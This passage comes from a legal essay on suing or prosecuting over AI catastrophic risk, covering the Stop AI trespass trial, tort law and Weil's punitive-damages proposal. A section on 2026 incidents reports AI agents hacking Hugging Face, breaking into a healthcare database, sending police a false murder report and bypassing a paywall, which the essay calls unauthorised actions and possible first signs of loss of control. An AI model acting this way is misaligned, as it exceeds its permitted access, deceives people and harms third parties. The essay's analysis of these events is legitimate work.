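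Johnson proposed that judges look at the people instead of the physics, using questions familiar to courts. They would ask whether the theory behind a safety assurance might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, whether their organisation discouraged doubt, and whether they had a personal stake in the answer. CERN did badly on the last question, because the two main papers on black holes had no author from outside CERN. Johnson reported that physicists had called a one-in-5,000 chance of destroying the Earth "comfortable". He compared CERN to a drug company that sells a medicine because a panel of its own employees considers it safe.

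The method's weakness is that a biased scientist can still be right. Evidence of bias gives a judge a reason to distrust an assurance of safety, but doesn't show that the experiment is dangerous. Such evidence would justify an independent review better than a permanent shutdown.

This kind of review suits AI better than it suited the LHC, however. A judge could ask who tested a model, whether they could delay its release, and how often the developer had withdrawn an earlier assurance. The answers are in emails and incident logs, which a judge can read without understanding neural networks.

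### The prosecution of Stop AI

A criminal defendant doesn't need standing, because the state has already brought her to court. Members of Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group that wants a permanent ban on developing AI, hoped to raise the danger of AI in court this way. They blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices several times from September 2024. Before an early trial date, Stop AI announced that it would argue necessity because OpenAI was, it said, "building something that could kill everyone".

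Necessity excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, such as breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard. In California the defendant has to prove it, and the standard jury instruction lists six requirements. On 22 February 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat in front of it. The police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. By the summer of 2026, only one member of the group, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, had stood trial in San Francisco.

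| What the defendant must show | How it applied to Kaufmyn |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm | She feared a future system, and nobody could say when it would exist |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | She could have protested on the pavement or campaigned for a new law |
| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Easy to show if the danger is extinction, though a chained door carries its own risks |
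| She actually believed the act was necessary | Probably her best point, as she was willing to go to jail for it |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | An expert could support the fear of AI, but hardly the belief that a padlock would help |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | No difficulty |

Most political protesters fail the second requirement. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), people who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over US policy in El Salvador tried to argue necessity. The Ninth Circuit held that protesters who break a law other than the one they object to can never use this defence, because they can always lobby Congress. A California court needn't follow that decision, but a prosecutor can make the same argument to a jury.

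The defence also subpoenaed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Judge Maria Evangelista left it to the trial judge to decide whether he had to testify, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

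News reports don't mention a formal ruling on that defence by the trial judge, Michael Begert. He evidently allowed some of it, because Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn. Russell argued that developers of ever more capable AI should have to give rigorous safety guarantees, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*. At Musk's trial that spring, a federal judge had stopped Russell from mentioning catastrophe. The two judges probably differed because Kaufmyn's defence required her to prove the harm she feared.

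The jury convicted her on all four counts. Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she would serve starting on 14 August 2026, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

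ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. A juror could have believed everything Russell said and still voted to convict, since OpenAI's engineers could keep building AI even with the front door blocked. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but it is very little evidence of what the jurors think of the danger.

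### Why tort law needs an injury

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is the more obvious place to argue about danger. Negligence depends on how likely and how bad a harm was. Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California courts can find a design defective because its risks outweigh its benefits. A jury applying that test to an AI model would have to consider the model's dangers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI go ahead after a 14-year-old user's suicide, so such software can sometimes count as a product.

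Neither claim usually covers fear alone. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people who lived near a landfill feared getting cancer after drinking water contaminated with toxic waste. The California Supreme Court held that they could ordinarily recover damages for that fear only if they would more likely than not develop the disease. Few people would claim that AI will more likely than not kill them, and a plaintiff who fears AI would also lack the physical exposure that the residents had.

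Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. As Johnson observed, traditional tort law awards no damages for death itself, and modern statutes mostly compensate surviving relatives, so the largest possible harm would cost the wrongdoer nothing. If a catastrophe left survivors, the damages could still exceed everything the developer owned. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a suit by four nonprofits, quotes a warning in Anthropic's amended registration statement about the scale of harm from a catastrophic incident, which the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover. Liability therefore gives developers the least reason to be careful about the worst outcomes.

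### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way to make AI developers pay for taking uninsurable risks. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no court could make the developer pay for it. A developer that takes such risks will probably also cause some smaller accidents, whose victims could still sue and collect compensation. Weil would let juries add punitive damages in those cases, to charge the developer for the larger risk it took. Courts now award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct.

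He wants the awards to satisfy two principles. The punitive damages a developer can expect to pay should equal the uninsurable harm it can be expected to cause, and the largest awards should go to the accidents that are most closely related to the catastrophe. One way to write this is

D₁ = U × e₁ ÷ (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …)

where D₁ is the punitive award for the first kind of accident, U the expected uninsurable harm, p the probability of each kind of accident, and e a measure of how far precautions against that accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

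Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss worth $1,000 trillion, so U is $1 billion. It also has a 10 percent chance of escaping a test and wrecking a company's servers, with e at 0.8, and a 50 percent chance of injuring a patient with bad medical advice, with e at only 0.02. The sum in brackets is 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09, and the awards are

escape: $1 billion × 0.8 ÷ 0.09 ≈ $8.9 billion

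medical advice: $1 billion × 0.02 ÷ 0.09 ≈ $222 million

Weighted by their probabilities, the awards add up to the $1 billion. A developer that expected to pay them would spend heavily on containing its agents, and somewhat less on its medical advice, even if it would owe no damages for a catastrophe.

The idea is attractive partly because the plaintiff has an ordinary injury, so standing is no problem. A small probability of an enormous loss also counts in proportion to the size of the loss. The developer decides which precautions to take, and it knows far more about its models than a legislature does.

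Existing law is a serious obstacle. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and Weil would have to drop that requirement to cover honest risk-taking. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the escape did $20 million of damage, that would limit the punitive award to about $180 million, a fiftieth of what the formula requires. The court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and a catastrophe that never happened has harmed nobody.

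Weil's supporters can cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But the threatened loss was a few million dollars in oil and gas royalties. Without a statute, few judges would extend that reasoning to human extinction. A legislature could avoid part of the problem by charging developers a civil penalty for each dangerous incident, with the amount not set by a jury.

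The formula also requires a value for U, which depends on the sort of probability that Russell declined to endorse. If one expert estimates one in a million and another estimates one in 100,000, the second estimate leads to an award ten times as large, and a judge has no good way to choose between the estimates.

A deeper objection is that a smaller accident may never happen. If the only kind of warning is an escape that leads to a lawsuit, and such an escape has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the award rises to $1 trillion. Most developers couldn't pay that, so the scheme would fail for the same reason as ordinary liability. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide incidents or buy the victims' silence, so the proposal would need to include compulsory reporting. It would probably work better as a model for legislation than as an argument in a lawsuit today.

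### The agent incidents of 2026

The accidents that Weil's proposal depends on were largely hypothetical when he published it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 changed that, and developers then began finding other cases in their records. The nonprofits say in their complaint that the number of cases under investigation grew from dozens to hundreds to thousands, and they name several of them.

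| Incident, according to the complaint | Developer | Possible loss to a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hacked an outside platform, Hugging Face | OpenAI | Cost of repairs and investigation, and any damage to data |
| An agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library | OpenAI | Little, if the attempt failed |
| An agent got into an Australian government healthcare database | OpenAI | Cost of responding, and loss of privacy if it read patients' records |
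| A model sent Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder | Anthropic | Wasted police time, and harm to anyone it wrongly accused |
| A model bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data | Anthropic | An unpaid fee |

Each of these incidents caused an injury or something close to one, though none was a catastrophe and some were barely serious enough for legal action. They happened because agents did things nobody had authorised, and many researchers expect a loss of control to begin the same way. A plaintiff could therefore explain the wider danger to a jury as part of showing how much care the developer should have taken.

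Negligence fits the Hugging Face attack best, because OpenAI continued its tests despite earlier warning signs, and a jury could well find that careless. Product liability fits less well, because it normally applies to products already on the market, and these agents were still in testing. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue if they lost at least $5,000, but it expressly excludes claims over negligently designed software. It also covers only intentional access, and OpenAI would say that no human there intended to break into anything.

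The victim would also have to show the right kind of damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak could not recover in negligence, since the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. A platform would have a better case if an AI agent corrupted its files than if it only paid consultants to check that nothing was missing. A company with a good claim may still prefer to settle quietly, particularly if it does business with the developer.

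The known suits over these incidents seek court orders, not compensation for a victim. California's attorney general brought one. The four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed theirs in state court in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) reports that they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies and asked a judge to freeze frontier AI development. The next day, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Anyone considering a damages suit could search the dockets for earlier ones.

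Their choice of court is clever because the federal rule under which Wagner lost doesn't bind California's courts. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct, but the California Supreme Court reads this requirement broadly. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), it held that an organisation can meet the requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it complains of. A nonprofit that had to drop other work to deal with rogue agents might qualify even if no agent ever accessed its computers.

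Their complaint also quotes AI developers on the danger, while Wagner had no comparable statements from CERN. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

The suit's weak point is the order the nonprofits want. Bot Mutiny reported that they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI that develops better AI) and building AGI or superintelligence. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop business practices that are unfair or break another law, but California's law on frontier AI regulates developers without banning AGI. A judge who thinks the AI agents broke hacking laws could order better containment and still see no basis for halting the industry. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic,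 Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thought the evidence that AI systems had circumvented controls was credible but the existential claims were speculative. A court may well agree, which would make the suit more useful for improving test environments than for preventing extinction.

### Which obstacles come from the choice of claim

Business law explains why a jury in Oakland could not hear Russell talk about catastrophe, even though a jury in San Francisco heard him defend a woman who feared one. It doesn't explain why Wagner lost, and most of the other obstacles come from rules that apply to almost any lawsuit.

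| Obstacle | Does a different claim remove it? |
|---|---|
| The danger is irrelevant to the claim | Yes. Negligence and the necessity defence both make it relevant |
| The plaintiff has no injury of its own | Partly. A hacked company has one, and California's courts accept less than federal courts do |
| The harm has not happened and is not likely soon | No, unless the plaintiff sues over a smaller harm |
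| Nobody can defend a probability of extinction | No, but a plaintiff can choose a claim that doesn't need one |
| Damages must stay in proportion to the plaintiff's own loss | No. Weil's awards would probably need a statute, and might still face a constitutional challenge |
| Judges leave the choice of acceptable risk to legislatures | Mostly no. Gillmor gave this reason in a case with no business claim in it |

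There are good reasons for the general rules, since without them anyone with a frightening theory could stop a laboratory. But waiting for an injury works only if the court still exists afterward to deal with it. That is true for most accidents. If an agent wrecks a company's servers, the company can still sue and a court can still hear the case. After human extinction there would be no one to sue and no court to hear the case, whatever type of claim the law allowed.
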